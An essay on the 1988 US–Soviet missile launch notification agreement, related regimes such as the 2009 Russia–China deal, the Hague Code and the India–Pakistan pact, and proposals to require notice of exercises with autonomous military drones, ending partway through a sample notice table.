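# The 1988 US–Soviet Launch Notification Agreement as a Model for Military AI

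## What the 1988 agreement requires and why notice works

The launch notification agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a short treaty that their foreign ministers signed in Moscow on 31 May 1988. It requires each country to give the other at least 24 hours' notice of when and where it plans to launch a long-range ballistic missile and where the missile will come down. Russia inherited the Soviet side, and the agreement is still in force. Russia and China made a similar one in 2009. Writers on military AI have treated such agreements as a model for giving notice of major AI tests or of exercises with autonomous systems (military machines that choose some of their own actions in the field). How well the model fits depends on why notice works for missiles.

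For its first minutes, a missile test looks just like an attack. The same rocket leaves the same kind of silo or submarine, and the satellites and radars of the other side's early-warning system detect the same heat and climb. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes about half an hour to reach another continent, and a submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) can arrive sooner, so leaders who believe an attack is under way have minutes to decide whether to fire back.

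The nuclear powers cannot easily stop testing either. *US tests nuclear-capable missile before Trump, Xi, Putin summit* (Cook, 2026) gives the usual American reasons for several launches a year, which are to check whether old missiles still work, collect data on accuracy and train the crews. The Minuteman III, the American land-based ICBM, was planned to serve for ten years and has served for more than five decades, so there is good reason to check whether it still works.

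In 1995, Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an attack with American SLBMs (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, *Mitigating Miscalculation*, 2026). The 1988 agreement did not cover that launch, since Norway is not a party and the rocket was neither an ICBM nor an SLBM, but the agreement is meant to prevent this kind of error.

Launch notification here means telling another state, before a missile or rocket goes up, when and where it will be launched. Diplomats call this kind of arrangement a confidence-building measure, which is a step, such as sharing information or giving notice, that makes states less likely to misread each other without limiting their weapons. The 1988 agreement does not remove any missiles or forbid any launches.

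### From the 1971 duty to the Moscow signing

The two governments had agreed to more limited forms of notice before 1988. Their 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of accidental war required each to announce a planned missile launch only if the missile would fly beyond its own territory toward the other country. It did not cover a Soviet test that stayed inside the country or flew over an ocean away from the United States. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement added warnings to ships and aircraft, but these warnings did not have to identify the hazard as a missile.

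SALT II, the arms treaty of 1979, would have gone a little further. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Notifications of Launches of Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles and Submarine-Launched Ballistic Missiles*, Article XVI required notice of multiple ICBM launches, and of single launches that would extend beyond national territory, but did not cover submarine-launched missiles (SLBMs). Alberque and colleagues describe the clause as covering SLBMs too, which does not match the Department's account. The treaty never took effect, as President Carter withdrew it from the Senate after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

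In November 1982 President Reagan proposed a simpler measure, which was to give notice of every test launch, whatever its direction. According to Alberque and colleagues, his proposal included ICBMs, SLBMs and land-based intermediate-range missiles. Moscow refused to agree to such measures outside a full treaty, and for some years the idea remained part of the negotiations on the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), where both sides drafted much the same language.

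In mid-May 1988 the Americans proposed taking the notification clause out of the START draft and concluding it separately, according to a White House statement of 31 May (Reagan Library, 1988). The Soviets agreed on the Sunday before the signing and handed over a text very close to the American one. The foreign ministers signed two days later, while START took another three years. The split was mostly a way to have something ready for a summit, but it also meant that the duty to notify no longer depended on the survival of any larger treaty.

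The 1988 agreement does not cover intermediate-range missiles, an omission that began to matter in 2024. The two countries had already agreed in the 1987 INF Treaty to scrap their land-based missiles of that class, which may be why nobody minded the omission at the time.

A channel for sending notices was also already in place. Members of Congress had been urging a joint crisis office since 1982, and in September 1987 the two governments agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow to exchange notices under arms agreements. Translators and technical experts staff the centers. A launch notice therefore goes to people who handle such messages routinely, which is better than having an ambassador call at night.

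### The six articles

The treaty text, which the U.S. Department of State publishes with its account, takes up little more than a page.

Article I requires each party to notify the other, through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, at least 24 hours before "any launch of a strategic ballistic missile", meaning an ICBM or an SLBM. The notice must state the planned launch date, the launch area and the expected impact area. The word "any" closes the gaps left in 1971 and 1979, because the duty now applies whatever the missile's direction or distance and whether or not it leaves national territory. The notice need not give the hour of launch, the type of missile, the number of warheads or the purpose of the flight.

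Article II makes a notice valid for four days, counting from the launch date given in it. If the notifying side delays the launch within those four days or cancels it, it does not have to send another message. Test launches are often delayed by weather or a faulty valve, and without this rule each delay would require a correction that someone could forget to send.

Article III sets how much detail a notice must give, which varies with how secret the launch point is. For a launch from land, the notice names the launch area. (Alberque and colleagues call this area "precise", but the text does not use that word.) For a launch from a submarine, it need only name a quadrant of an ocean, which is a ninety-degree sector covering about a quarter of it, or a body of water such as a sea or bay. The notice must give geographic coordinates for the impact area, either of the corners of a zone or of the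 centre of a circle with a stated radius, but the notifying party chooses how large to make the area.

On 28 October 2026 the Russian defence ministry reported that a submerged submarine in the Sea of Okhotsk had fired a Bulava SLBM. The missile almost certainly landed on a test range on the Kanin Peninsula, in the Russian Arctic. Under Article III, Russia could give the launch area simply as "Sea of Okhotsk". That sea covers well over a million square kilometres, so the notice would give an American submarine hunter almost no help in finding the submarine.

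The remaining articles set the agreement's administrative terms. Article IV provides for consultations "as mutually agreed", so neither side can force a meeting. Article V does not affect obligations under other agreements. Article VI brought the agreement into force on signature, for an unlimited duration, and lets either party leave on 12 months' written notice.

The 1988 agreement has no inspection clause and no procedure for complaints. START I, signed in 1991, was far more demanding, requiring a party to state in advance the radio frequencies on which a test missile would broadcast its flight data and whether it would encrypt that data. Those provisions lapsed in December 2009, while the 1988 agreement remained in force.

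### Why it works for missiles

Five features of missile launches together explain why the agreement has value despite having no inspectors and so little detail. Any proposal to copy it needs to be tested against these five conditions.

1. The other side will see the event anyway. A large rocket cannot leave the ground unobserved by a state with warning satellites, so the notifying side gives up no secret by admitting that a launch will take place.

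2. The event could be taken for an attack. If nobody would misread it, notice of it may be courteous but does nothing for safety.

3. The event is discrete and physically defined. A missile has either left its tube or it has not, and the two sides were able to write "ICBM" and "SLBM" into the text without defining either.

4. The other side can check the notice against its sensors. Date, launch area and impact area are all things that satellites and radars can observe or work out from the flight path. This checking takes the place of inspection.

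5. The notice gives little away. It reveals nothing about how the missile performs, and only a very rough position for a submarine.

The more discreet a notice is, the harder it is to check. A notice that gave the whole Pacific as its impact area would be perfectly discreet and almost impossible to check. Article III lets the notifying party choose the size of the area, so the agreement relies on each side wanting the other to believe its notices. That is reasonable to assume for a real test, since the tester would suffer if the other side panicked.

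How much does a notice change what the receiving side ought to believe? A made-up example helps. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates of anything. Suppose that in a severe crisis 5% of launches of this kind would be attacks and the other 95% tests. Suppose also that states announce 99% of their tests, and that an attacker sends a false notice 10% of the time. Out of 10,000 such launches:

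| | Tests | Attacks | Chance that a launch in this row is an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 9,405 | 50 | about 0.5% |
| Unannounced | 95 | 450 | about 83% |

The last column applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. For an announced launch, it gives (0.10 × 0.05) ÷ (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.95), about 0.005. For an unannounced launch, it gives (0.90 × 0.05) ÷ (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95), about 0.83.

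So notice cuts the other side's estimate of the probability that a launch is an attack from 5% to half a percent. But a forgotten notice raises that estimate by much more. The 95 harmless tests that somebody failed to announce look like probable attacks. Before the two countries had any habit of notifying, each of those tests would have carried the same 5% suspicion as any other launch.

If states announce only 90% of their tests, an announced launch is still an attack less than 1% of the time, but the figure for an unannounced launch falls from 83% to about 32%, because more of the unannounced launches are tests. In calm times, when one launch in a thousand is an attack, an unannounced launch would be an attack about 8% of the time, which is worrying but low enough to allow a telephone call before responding. Failure to announce a test is therefore most dangerous in a serious crisis between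 states that reliably announce their tests. That is a good argument for the four-day window and for a permanent office whose staff send these messages routinely.

The result depends most on the 10% assumption. If attackers announced their launches as often as testers do, a notice would carry no information and the probability would stay at 5%. Two requirements discourage attackers from doing so. An attacker who gives 24 hours' notice draws attention to a launch that is supposed to be a surprise. The notice must also give the impact area, so if it names the Arctic and radar shows the missile heading for North Dakota, the lie is exposed within minutes. Notice works because a false one puts the attacker's surprise at risk and is easy to catch, and that depends far more on the sensors than on the treaty.

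### The record

Neither government publishes the notices. Alberque and colleagues found no reported disruption since 1988, but they describe the information on compliance as largely confidential. There seems to be no public count of the notices each side has sent or of how many came late. Outsiders have only official statements, which are most useful when they come from the side that received a notice.

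The agreement's hardest test so far began in 2023, when Russia stopped implementing New START on 28 February. That 2010 treaty capped the two countries' deployed strategic nuclear weapons and had its own rules on notices. A month later, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov indicated that Russia had ended all notices, but the next day he said it would keep sending those due under the 1988 agreement. According to ClickOrlando's *Russia to keep missile test notices under Cold War era deal* (2023), Ryabkov would not say whether those notices would cover every test that New START had covered.

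On 11 April 2023 Russia fired an ICBM from the Astrakhan region at a range in Kazakhstan. Ryabkov said Russia had notified Washington as usual, according to Interfax's *Russia notifies U.S. about ICBM test launch*. The 1971 rule would hardly have covered that flight, which did not head towards the United States. In November the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed that Moscow had received the American notice of a Minuteman III test, according to TASS's *US notifies Russia of Minuteman III ICBM test launch, says Kremlin*.

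The United States also treated the two agreements separately. It responded to Russia's conduct by withholding the notices due under New START but kept sending those due under the 1988 agreement, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), which covers 2024 and describes the 1988 agreement as in force "independent of New START". The separation made in May 1988 had allowed these notices to continue. The public version of the report has no chapter on Russia's compliance with the 1988 agreement, and it warns that some findings may appear only in secret annexes.

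The agreement probably did not require the best-known notice of recent years. On 21 November 2024 Russia struck the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with a new ballistic missile, the Oreshnik. Peskov said that an automatic message had gone to Washington 30 minutes beforehand, according to Meduza's *Russia pre-notified Washington about missile strike on Dnipro* (2024), and a Pentagon spokeswoman confirmed a notice "briefly before the launch" through the risk reduction channel. This was far less than the agreement's 24 hours, but Peskov argued in TASS's *Kremlin clarifies notification process for Oreshnik missile launch* that Russia had no duty to notify at all, because the Oreshnik is an intermediate-range missile, not an intercontinental one.

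The text of the 1988 agreement favors Peskov's reading. It covers ICBMs and SLBMs, and the Pentagon also classed the Oreshnik as intermediate-range, although the missile derives from a Russian ICBM, the RS-26. A few days later, Deputy Minister Ryabkov said in TASS's *Russia expects US to continue warning about ballistic missile launches as well* that Russia had sent the notice under 1989 agreements on early warning of missile launches. The US–Soviet agreement of 1989 concerns strategic exercises with heavy bombers, so this looks like a slip for 1988, and it contradicts Peskov either way. The episode is poor evidence of compliance, but it is rather good evidence that the channel is useful, because Russia chose to use it even while attacking a third country with a missile that the US, relying on its sensors, could have mistaken for something worse.

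New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries with no legally binding limits on their deployed strategic weapons (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, 2026), but the launch notices continued. In early March the United States tested another Minuteman III. When a reporter asked whether Washington had warned Moscow, Ryabkov replied that the 1988 agreement "is working" (B92, *Moscow admits*, 2026). In August the Russian foreign ministry dismissed an appeal by 41 states for wider notification, arguing in part that Russia and the United States already exchange such notices (RT, *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет*, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), updated on 19 November, lists launch notification among the measures to which Russian officials have restated their commitment.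 It also mentions a bill, H.R. 8086, that would give the American risk reduction center a statutory basis.

Alberque and colleagues suggested checking whether the State Department's next compliance report, due in April 2026, would still mention the agreement, but no 2026 edition appears to be public as of early December. They infer continued compliance from the fact that neither government has accused the other of a breach. This silence is stronger evidence than silence usually is, because each side can see the other's launches for itself and would know at once if one came without notice, and because Washington was willing to accuse Moscow publicly of violating New START. It does not rule out a late or careless notice that the two governments dealt with privately.

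## The 2009 Russia–China agreement and attempts at wider notification

Russia also has a launch notification agreement with China, which the two governments signed in Beijing on 13 October 2009. It was mostly Russia's idea. Most Chinese ICBM tests fly north or north-east, towards Russian territory. In April 2008 President Putin told President Bush that the Russian foreign minister was working hard on such a deal, according to a record of the conversation that Alberque and colleagues cite.

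Until then, China had stayed out of bilateral arms control with either Russia or the United States. Li Daguang of China's National Defense University called missile launches "core state secrets rarely disclosed with other countries", according to Chinese press coverage cited in Arms Control Today's *China, Russia Agree on Launch Notification*. Official Chinese media also stressed that the agreement does not limit either side's arsenal.

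### What the 2009 agreement covers

The agreement requires notice of a ballistic missile launch only when the missile has a range of more than 2,000 km and one party fires it towards the other. The listed directions are west, north-west, north and north-east for China, and east, north-east, south and south-east for Russia. The parties must also give notice of space rocket launches in any direction. This includes rockets a party launches from another country's territory (Russia uses the Baikonur site in Kazakhstan) and rockets other countries launch from that party's territory.

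The 2,000 km threshold covers some missiles that the 1988 agreement does not. If Russia fired an Oreshnik eastwards, it would have to notify China but not the United States. But many launches fall outside the 2009 agreement because they fly in directions it does not list. The Bulava that Russia fired in October 2026 flew roughly north-west from the Sea of Okhotsk, so Russia had to notify the United States but not China. China's missile tests into the South Pacific in 2024 and 2026 flew south-east, which is not on China's list either. Alberque and colleagues think that the direction of a test matters less and less. In 2021 China tested a weapon that travels part of the way round the Earth in orbit, and such a weapon could hit Russia even if China launched it in the opposite direction.

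The launching side must send a notice between 30 days and 24 hours before the launch, and the notice stays valid for 14 days. It gives the type of vehicle (missile or space rocket), the launch area, the date and the time. Notices under the 1988 agreement do not give the time. The notice also gives the impact area for a missile or the compass bearing for a space rocket. For launches at sea, the drafters copied the loose 1988 rule on naming the launch area. One notice can cover a group of missiles fired within an hour of each other. Within 48 hours after a launch, the launching side must send a second notice to confirm it.

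Under the agreement's oddest clause, each party could withhold advance notice of one covered missile launch during the first five years, and of two a year after that. A Russian officer who sees an unannounced Chinese missile can therefore suppose that Beijing has used one of its exemptions. The exemptions make a missing notice less alarming, but they also make the system less informative and a breach very hard to prove.

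| | 1988 agreement | 2009 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles | Every ICBM and SLBM | Range above 2,000 km, in listed directions |
| Space rockets | Not covered | All |
| Advance notice | At least 24 hours | 24 hours to 30 days |
| Validity | 4 days | 14 days |
| Notice after launch | None | Within 48 hours |
| Permitted omissions | None | Two missile launches a year, after the first five years |
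| Channel | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | Probably the defence ministries |
| Duration | Unlimited | Ten years, extended to 16 December 2030 |

Launch notices presumably pass between the two defence ministries, since a Russian first deputy defence minister and a deputy chief of the Chinese general staff signed the agreement, the two defence ministers signed its extension, and the ministries have had a direct line since 2008. Alberque and colleagues do not name any office that handles the notices.

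The agreement took effect on 16 December 2010 for ten years. The ministers signed an extension by video link on 15 December 2020, a day before it would have lapsed, and the Chinese government gave the signing date as the start of the extension. But the lower house of the Russian parliament ratified the extension only in October 2021, according to TASS's *Russia’s lower house extends ballistic missile launch notification deal with China*, and the Chinese foreign ministry later said that it had come into effect on 1 December 2021 (CGTN, 2021). The two sides probably applied it provisionally in between.

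Both governments praise the agreement. The Russian defence ministry said in 2020 that it had "proven its effectiveness", according to the journal New Defence Order. Strategy, and that American missile defences and plans for new missiles in Asia made it more relevant. TASS's *Russia-China deal on notifying of missile launches shows mutual trust, Moscow says* reported the Russian foreign ministry's view that the agreement had made relations more open. Outsiders cannot check these claims against the notices, which the agreement keeps confidential, as Interfax's *Medvedev signs into law bill ratifying Russian-Chinese agreement on missile launch notification* noted in 2010. They can confirm that the two states ratified the agreement and thought it worth renewing, but not that either has ever sent a notice on time. Because of the exemptions, even a foreign intelligence service that read every notice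 would struggle to tell whether a missing one broke the rules.

### The Norwegian rocket and the plans of 2000

Other attempts at notification were more ambitious, and a false alarm helped prompt one of them. On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. It climbed steeply and dropped its stages much as an SLBM fired from the Norwegian Sea would have. Russian radar crews reported a possible attack, and President Yeltsin's aides brought him the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear response. Within minutes the crews saw that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

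Norway had told Russia and other countries about the launch weeks beforehand, but the notice reached officials in Moscow and never got to the crews watching the radar. Analysts still disagree about how close Russia came to drastic action, but the incident shows that a permanent office for receiving notices helps only if it can reliably pass them to the early-warning system.

In September 1998 Presidents Yeltsin and Clinton agreed to share information on missile launches from their early-warning systems. A memorandum of June 2000 provided for a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would work together around the clock. The exchange would first cover American and Russian ICBMs and SLBMs, then shorter-range missiles and launches by other countries. A second memorandum, signed on 16 December 2000, added notices before and after launches. It covered space rockets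 and any ballistic missile that flew more than 500 km and climbed above 500 km. Bleek (2001) reported that the two governments had a year to put it into practice, in time for the opening of the new centre.

The 1988 agreement relies on the receiving side's own sensors, but Russia's were in decline after the Soviet collapse, so it could not check much. In a case like that of 1995, the centre, unlike a notice, would have let a Russian officer who saw a suspicious track ask the American at the next desk what American satellites showed. The American might have lied, but a lie would have been awkward to keep up if Russian radars soon showed something else.

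Neither plan went into operation. Talks stalled in 2001, when the new Bush administration put missile defence ahead of joint risk reduction. The two sides also disagreed about funding, tax and legal liability, as often happens when one government puts staff and equipment in another's capital. Russia then refused to carry out the December memorandum while the United States pursued missile defences with NATO in Europe. The Obama administration tried again but made little progress, and the effort ended after Russia violated the INF Treaty. Maloney (2024) writes in *Pursuing A Missile Pre-Launch Notification Agreement with China* that New START carried the plans forward, but Alberque and colleagues report that Russia and the United States were still negotiating how to start the centre after New START was signed, and later gave up.

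Missile defence mattered most, I would have thought, to anyone in Moscow deciding whether to help.

The money and liability problems seem like ones two willing governments could have settled. But Russia saw American interceptors as a threat to its own deterrent, and it used its cooperation on launch notifications as leverage against them.

### The Hague Code of Conduct

In 2002, states adopted the Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation, a voluntary code meant to make launch notification a worldwide practice. It grew out of a group of states that restrict exports of missile technology. Members send one another a yearly declaration on their missile and space rocket programmes and give notice of launches, stating the general class of the rocket, the planned time window, the launch area and the direction.

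As of August 2026, 145 states belong. Qatar became the 145th member in March 2024, according to NTI, an American non-profit organisation, and Finland's Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* still gave that total in August 2026. Alberque and colleagues give 145 in one place and 154 in another, but the second number looks like 145 with two digits swapped. Non-members include China, North Korea, Pakistan, Iran and Israel.

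nonproliferation.eu's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) notes that the code sets no deadline for a notice and does not firmly define which missiles need one. The code also has no inspectors or penalties. The two largest missile powers neglected it for years. The United States held back its notices while it waited for the 2000 plans to take effect. Russia began sending notices in 2004 but stopped in 2008, complaining among other things that the United States was sending none. The United States started in June 2010, hoping that Russia would resume. Members keep the notices confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how well either country has complied since.

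### India and Pakistan

The agreement that India and Pakistan signed on 3 October 2005 is much more exact. Each must give at least 72 hours' notice before a five-day window in which it plans to test a surface-to-surface ballistic missile. The notices go between the foreign ministries and the high commissions (the two countries' embassies). The agreement also bars launch sites within 40 km of the border or of the Line of Control that divides Kashmir, and missiles may not fly within 40 km of either line or land within 75 km. The 1988 agreement has no such rules, but India and Pakistan are neighbours, and a stray missile can come down in the other country within a minute or two.

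The agreement leaves out cruise missiles and missiles fired from submerged submarines. Compliance has been patchy even for the missiles it covers. Officials in New Delhi and Islamabad told Alberque and colleagues that the other side had failed to announce launches it should have announced.

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 km into Pakistani airspace and crashed. Extending advance notification to cruise missiles would have made no difference, because nobody can give three days' notice of an accident. Pakistan needed a call as soon as India knew about the launch. The two armies have had a hotline since the 1970s, but India did not use it. India acknowledged the launch 48 hours later at a press conference, and some Pakistani leaders still believe that it was deliberate.

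### Why China has no such agreement with the United States

Chinese officials have given several reasons for staying out of wider arrangements. They argue that the established missile powers wrote the Hague Code without enough regard for developing countries that want to launch satellites, and that it should be discussed at the United Nations. In talks among the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they have sometimes said that launch notices should be part of a broader deal that also addresses the imbalance between arsenals. When the United States proposed rules for encounters at sea like those it had with Moscow, China replied that such rules would imply a hostility that did not exist.

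Alberque and colleagues offer other explanations. American intelligence could learn from the notices where to look, which worries China because its missiles survive by moving around on trucks. China also tests many missiles (more in 2021 than the rest of the world combined) and may not want them counted. And some in Beijing fear that safety measures would encourage the United States to take more risks near China's coast.

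The worry about intelligence is reasonable but easy to overstate, since China already issues public warnings to aircraft and ships before many of its tests, and American satellites would detect the launches. Geography is probably a bigger reason that China and the United States have no notification agreement. China has normally not tested missiles eastwards, and American tests in the Pacific do not threaten Chinese territory, so neither side has had much reason to mistake the other's tests for an attack. Alberque and colleagues give the same explanation for the lack of a missile notification agreement between China and India.

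This changed on 25 September 2024, when China fired an ICBM more than 11,000 km into the Pacific, its first such test there since 1980. China notified the United States, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and reportedly France before the launch. According to Maloney, it gave about 24 hours' notice. A Pentagon spokesperson called the notice "a step in the right direction". In November the United States reciprocated by notifying China of a Minuteman III test.

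Maloney proposed turning this exchange into an agreement that would require 24 hours' notice before launches of missiles with a range of 2,000 km or more. The agreement would not be tied to any limits on China's arsenal. In the meantime, the United States would keep sending notices even if China sent none. Alberque and colleagues also wanted the American and Chinese leaders to build on the 2024 notice. They considered a three-way agreement with Russia but thought Russia would almost certainly refuse, because it insists that Britain and France join any multilateral nuclear talks.

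On 6 July 2026, a Chinese submarine fired a ballistic missile into the South Pacific, and China gave worse notice than it had previously. A State Department official said the notice came only a few hours before the launch and had too little detail, according to AsiaOne's *US criticises China for short notice ahead of missile test* (2026). *US Criticizes China Over Nuclear Missile Test in Pacific Ocean* (2026) reported that another American official later put it at "two hours' notice at best" for the countries that received any. Australia and New Zealand also said they had not had enough warning, according to ABC News' *China's ballistic missile launch was a message for the US* (2026).

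China's foreign ministry replied that it had informed the United States in advance and accused Washington of a "typical double standard", since American submarines fire strategic missiles every year (China Daily, *China rejects US criticism over missile test notification*, 2026). This did not really address the complaint, which was about how late the notice came. China did not deny that it gave only hours of notice, but it had no agreement with Washington that set a minimum.

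In August the United States and 40 other countries called for at least 24 hours' notice of ICBM, SLBM and space rocket launches. The Chinese ambassador in Geneva dismissed the appeal as political and said China's earlier notices had been voluntary and did not bind it to send more, according to nonproliferation.eu. So the 2024 notice did not set the precedent Maloney had hoped for.

China and the United States agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries after their leaders met in Washington in September, according to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. The memorandum could matter for launch notices because many American calls on the existing military telephone link have gone unanswered. On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin ended a summit in China with agreements on energy and nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi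 and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026).

### Do modest agreements last?

Alberque and colleagues conclude from this history that modest, clearly defined agreements between two states endure, while broad and intrusive ones often fail. The record fits this conclusion at first glance, since the agreements of 1988, 2005 and 2009 are all still in force, while the joint centre never opened and the Hague Code has been a disappointment.

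But there are only a handful of cases, and some fit the pattern poorly. The India–Pakistan agreement is the most precisely drafted, specifying distances in kilometres, yet its compliance record is among the worst known to outsiders. START I was far more intrusive than the December 2000 memorandum, but its rules on sharing flight data lasted until the treaty expired in 2009. Endurance is also a weak test of an agreement whose notices are secret and which places almost no burden on its parties.

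The December 2000 memorandum and the 2009 agreement set out nearly the same procedure. Both require notice between 30 days and 24 hours before a launch, a second notice within 48 hours after it, and coverage of all space rockets. The 2009 agreement is somewhat more modest because it has a higher range threshold and allows exemptions. Russia refused to carry out the procedure with the United States but later adopted it with China, so the intrusiveness of the notices can hardly have been the main obstacle. The 2009 agreement was independent of other arrangements, whereas the memorandum was tied to a joint centre and caught up in the dispute over missile defence.

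Whether a notification agreement lasts seems to depend more on keeping it separate from other disputes than on keeping it small. The 1988 agreement, once split off from START, outlived New START. The Hague Code suffered when Washington held back its own notices until the 2000 plans went ahead. Small agreements do have an advantage, mainly because they are easier to keep separate. If so, making launch notices part of a wider bargain over nuclear arsenals, as China wants, would make any agreement with the United States unlikely to last.

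## Proposals for notice of exercises with autonomous military systems

Researchers who propose confidence-building measures for military AI have borrowed more from the Incidents at Sea Agreement than from launch notification. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the 1972 agreement to stop their warships and aircraft from harassing and hitting each other on the high seas. Proposals for autonomous systems usually start with that agreement, and giving notice is only a small part of what they propose.

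### Who proposed what

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, co-wrote much of the early work. In *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) offered Cold War measures as one model for managing the risks of military AI, but thought they were unlikely to succeed unless states adapted them to present conditions. The abstract does not name a specific agreement. The reference list in *How Joe Biden can use confidence-building measures for military uses of AI* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2021) includes the 1972 agreement but neither the 1988 nor the 2009 agreement on launches.

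Horowitz and Paul Scharre went into more detail in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Their main historical examples are the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow and the Incidents at Sea Agreement. They mention neither launch agreement, even in the notes. They suggest an "international autonomous incidents agreement" that would set rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave around foreign forces. Under it, states could also tell each other when they might send autonomous systems into contested waters or airspace. This is their closest proposal to a launch notice, but it concerns deployments, not exercises. They offer all of these ideas for discussion without endorsing any of them.

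CNAS later turned to China. Its *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023) recommended negotiating confidence-building measures with Beijing, and its *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) recommended risk-reduction and crisis-management mechanisms with both China and Russia. Neither executive summary mentions a launch agreement. Jacob Stokes, who co-wrote both reports, also does not mention one in his testimony to a congressional commission, *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (2024). He suggested modest topics for early talks, such as ranking military uses of AI by risk and exchanging selected information on how each side tests its systems.

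Thomas Shugart, a retired American submarine officer, made the most concrete proposals in CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024). They cover uncrewed ships and aircraft, both remotely controlled and autonomous. He too builds on the 1972 agreement and later rules for encounters at sea. The web version of his report mentions neither launch agreement.

A notice requirement for drone exercises, modelled on the 1988 agreement, therefore goes a step beyond these papers, though much of their reasoning supports it.

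### The case for notice

Suppose an uncrewed patrol boat fires on a foreign warship. The warship's government has to work out whether the other side's leaders ordered the shot, the software failed, or the boat followed its programming in a situation its programmers had not imagined. Horowitz and Scharre give a similar example in their CNAS report. They admit that the problem is old, since governments cannot always tell whether a foreign captain is following orders, but they think autonomy makes it worse. They argue that a human officer can act sensibly on guidance such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", whereas a machine follows its programming even where that no longer makes sense. Nobody can call the machine back if it has lost its radio link.

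Part of this contrast is out of date, because AI systems have become much better since 2021 at following loosely worded instructions. But a foreign navy still cannot see what instructions the machine was given.

Stokes describes three ways in which autonomous drones could make a crisis worse. Leaders might take more risks with them because no crew would die. A rival might read a drone's movements as a provocation that its owner never intended. Or the drone might malfunction. Notice would not reduce the risk-taking, but it could help a good deal with misreading and somewhat with malfunctions. If a navy has said that twelve drone boats will spend a week in a certain area, their arrival needs no further explanation, and a boat that leaves the area is more likely to be seen as malfunctioning.

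Notice is also easier to agree on than a ban because it leaves both sides free to build and use whatever drones they like. Horowitz doubted that formal arms control would work for a general-purpose technology, remarking in CNAS's *Transcript from Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021) that there had never been arms control for electricity.

### Closer precedents than a missile launch

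The Incidents at Sea Agreement is mainly about behaviour. It requires ships to keep clear of one another and forbids mock attacks on the other side's ships. It also requires each side to give mariners and pilots notice, as a rule three to five days ahead, of anything it plans to do on the high seas that would endanger them. Naval officers from the two countries meet regularly to go over complaints, for which the 1988 agreement has no procedure.

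According to Shugart's CNAS report, the agreement made collisions and near-collisions rarer and less severe but did not end them. In February 1988, three months before the two governments signed the launch agreement, two Soviet warships reportedly bumped US Navy vessels.

The agreement applies poorly to drones. On 14 March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel in front of an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea and then struck it, and the drone was lost. In *Uncrewed but Confident*, Shugart (2024) argues that the Russian pilot's actions would have violated the agreement if the aircraft had carried a crew. He doubts that better rules would have saved the drone, though, because the pilot was harassing it on purpose.

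The closest US–Soviet precedent for notice of drone exercises is the September 1989 agreement to announce major strategic exercises. Each side must give at least 14 days' notice of the start of one major exercise a year that includes heavy bombers. It sends the notice through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which also carry launch notices. Two weeks is a reasonable period because staffs plan exercises months ahead, whereas a missile test can slip from day to day. "Major exercise" is a much vaguer term than "ICBM", but the drafters made it manageable by tying it to heavy bombers, which are hard to hide, and by requiring only one notice a year.

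The third precedent is a legally non-binding memorandum on notifying each other of major military activities, which the US and Chinese defence ministries signed in 2014. Despite its title, its first annexes dealt with sharing news of defence policy and strategy and with observing each other's exercises. The United States also wanted an annex on ballistic missile launches but did not get one, in keeping with China's general reluctance to announce them. An annex on exercises with uncrewed systems would be easy to draft, but it would depend on a military relationship that, in Shugart's account, China tends to treat as a reward for good American behaviour and withhold when relations are bad.

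### A sample notice

The table compares a hypothetical notice of a naval drone exercise with the notice that the 1988 agreement requires for a missile launch. In the hypothetical case, the US Navy sends the exercise notice to the Chinese defence ministry 14 days in advance.

| Field | Missile notice (1988) | Drone exercise notice (invented) | Can the receiver check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Launch date, valid for four days | 10 to 16 March; the start may slip by up to four days | Yes |
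| Place | Launch area | A zone in the Philippine Sea, with the coordinates of its corners | Yes |
| Outer limit | Impact area | No drone will go more than 10 nautical miles outside the zone | Yes, for surface vessels and aircraft |
| Forces | Not required | 12 uncrewed surface vessels, 20 small aircraft, 2 crewed escort ships | Partly; small craft are easy to miss |
| Weapons | Not required | No live weapons on the uncrewed vessels | Partly, by looking at them |
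| Behaviour | Not required | Drones keep 2 nautical miles from foreign ships and do not follow them | Yes, by sailing past |
| Contact | Not required | An escort ship answers for all the drones on the usual marine radio channel | Yes, by calling |
| Autonomy | Not required | The vessels steer themselves; a person must approve any use of weapons | No |
| Loss of control | Not required | The sender will telephone if a vessel stops obeying | Not until the vessel misbehaves |

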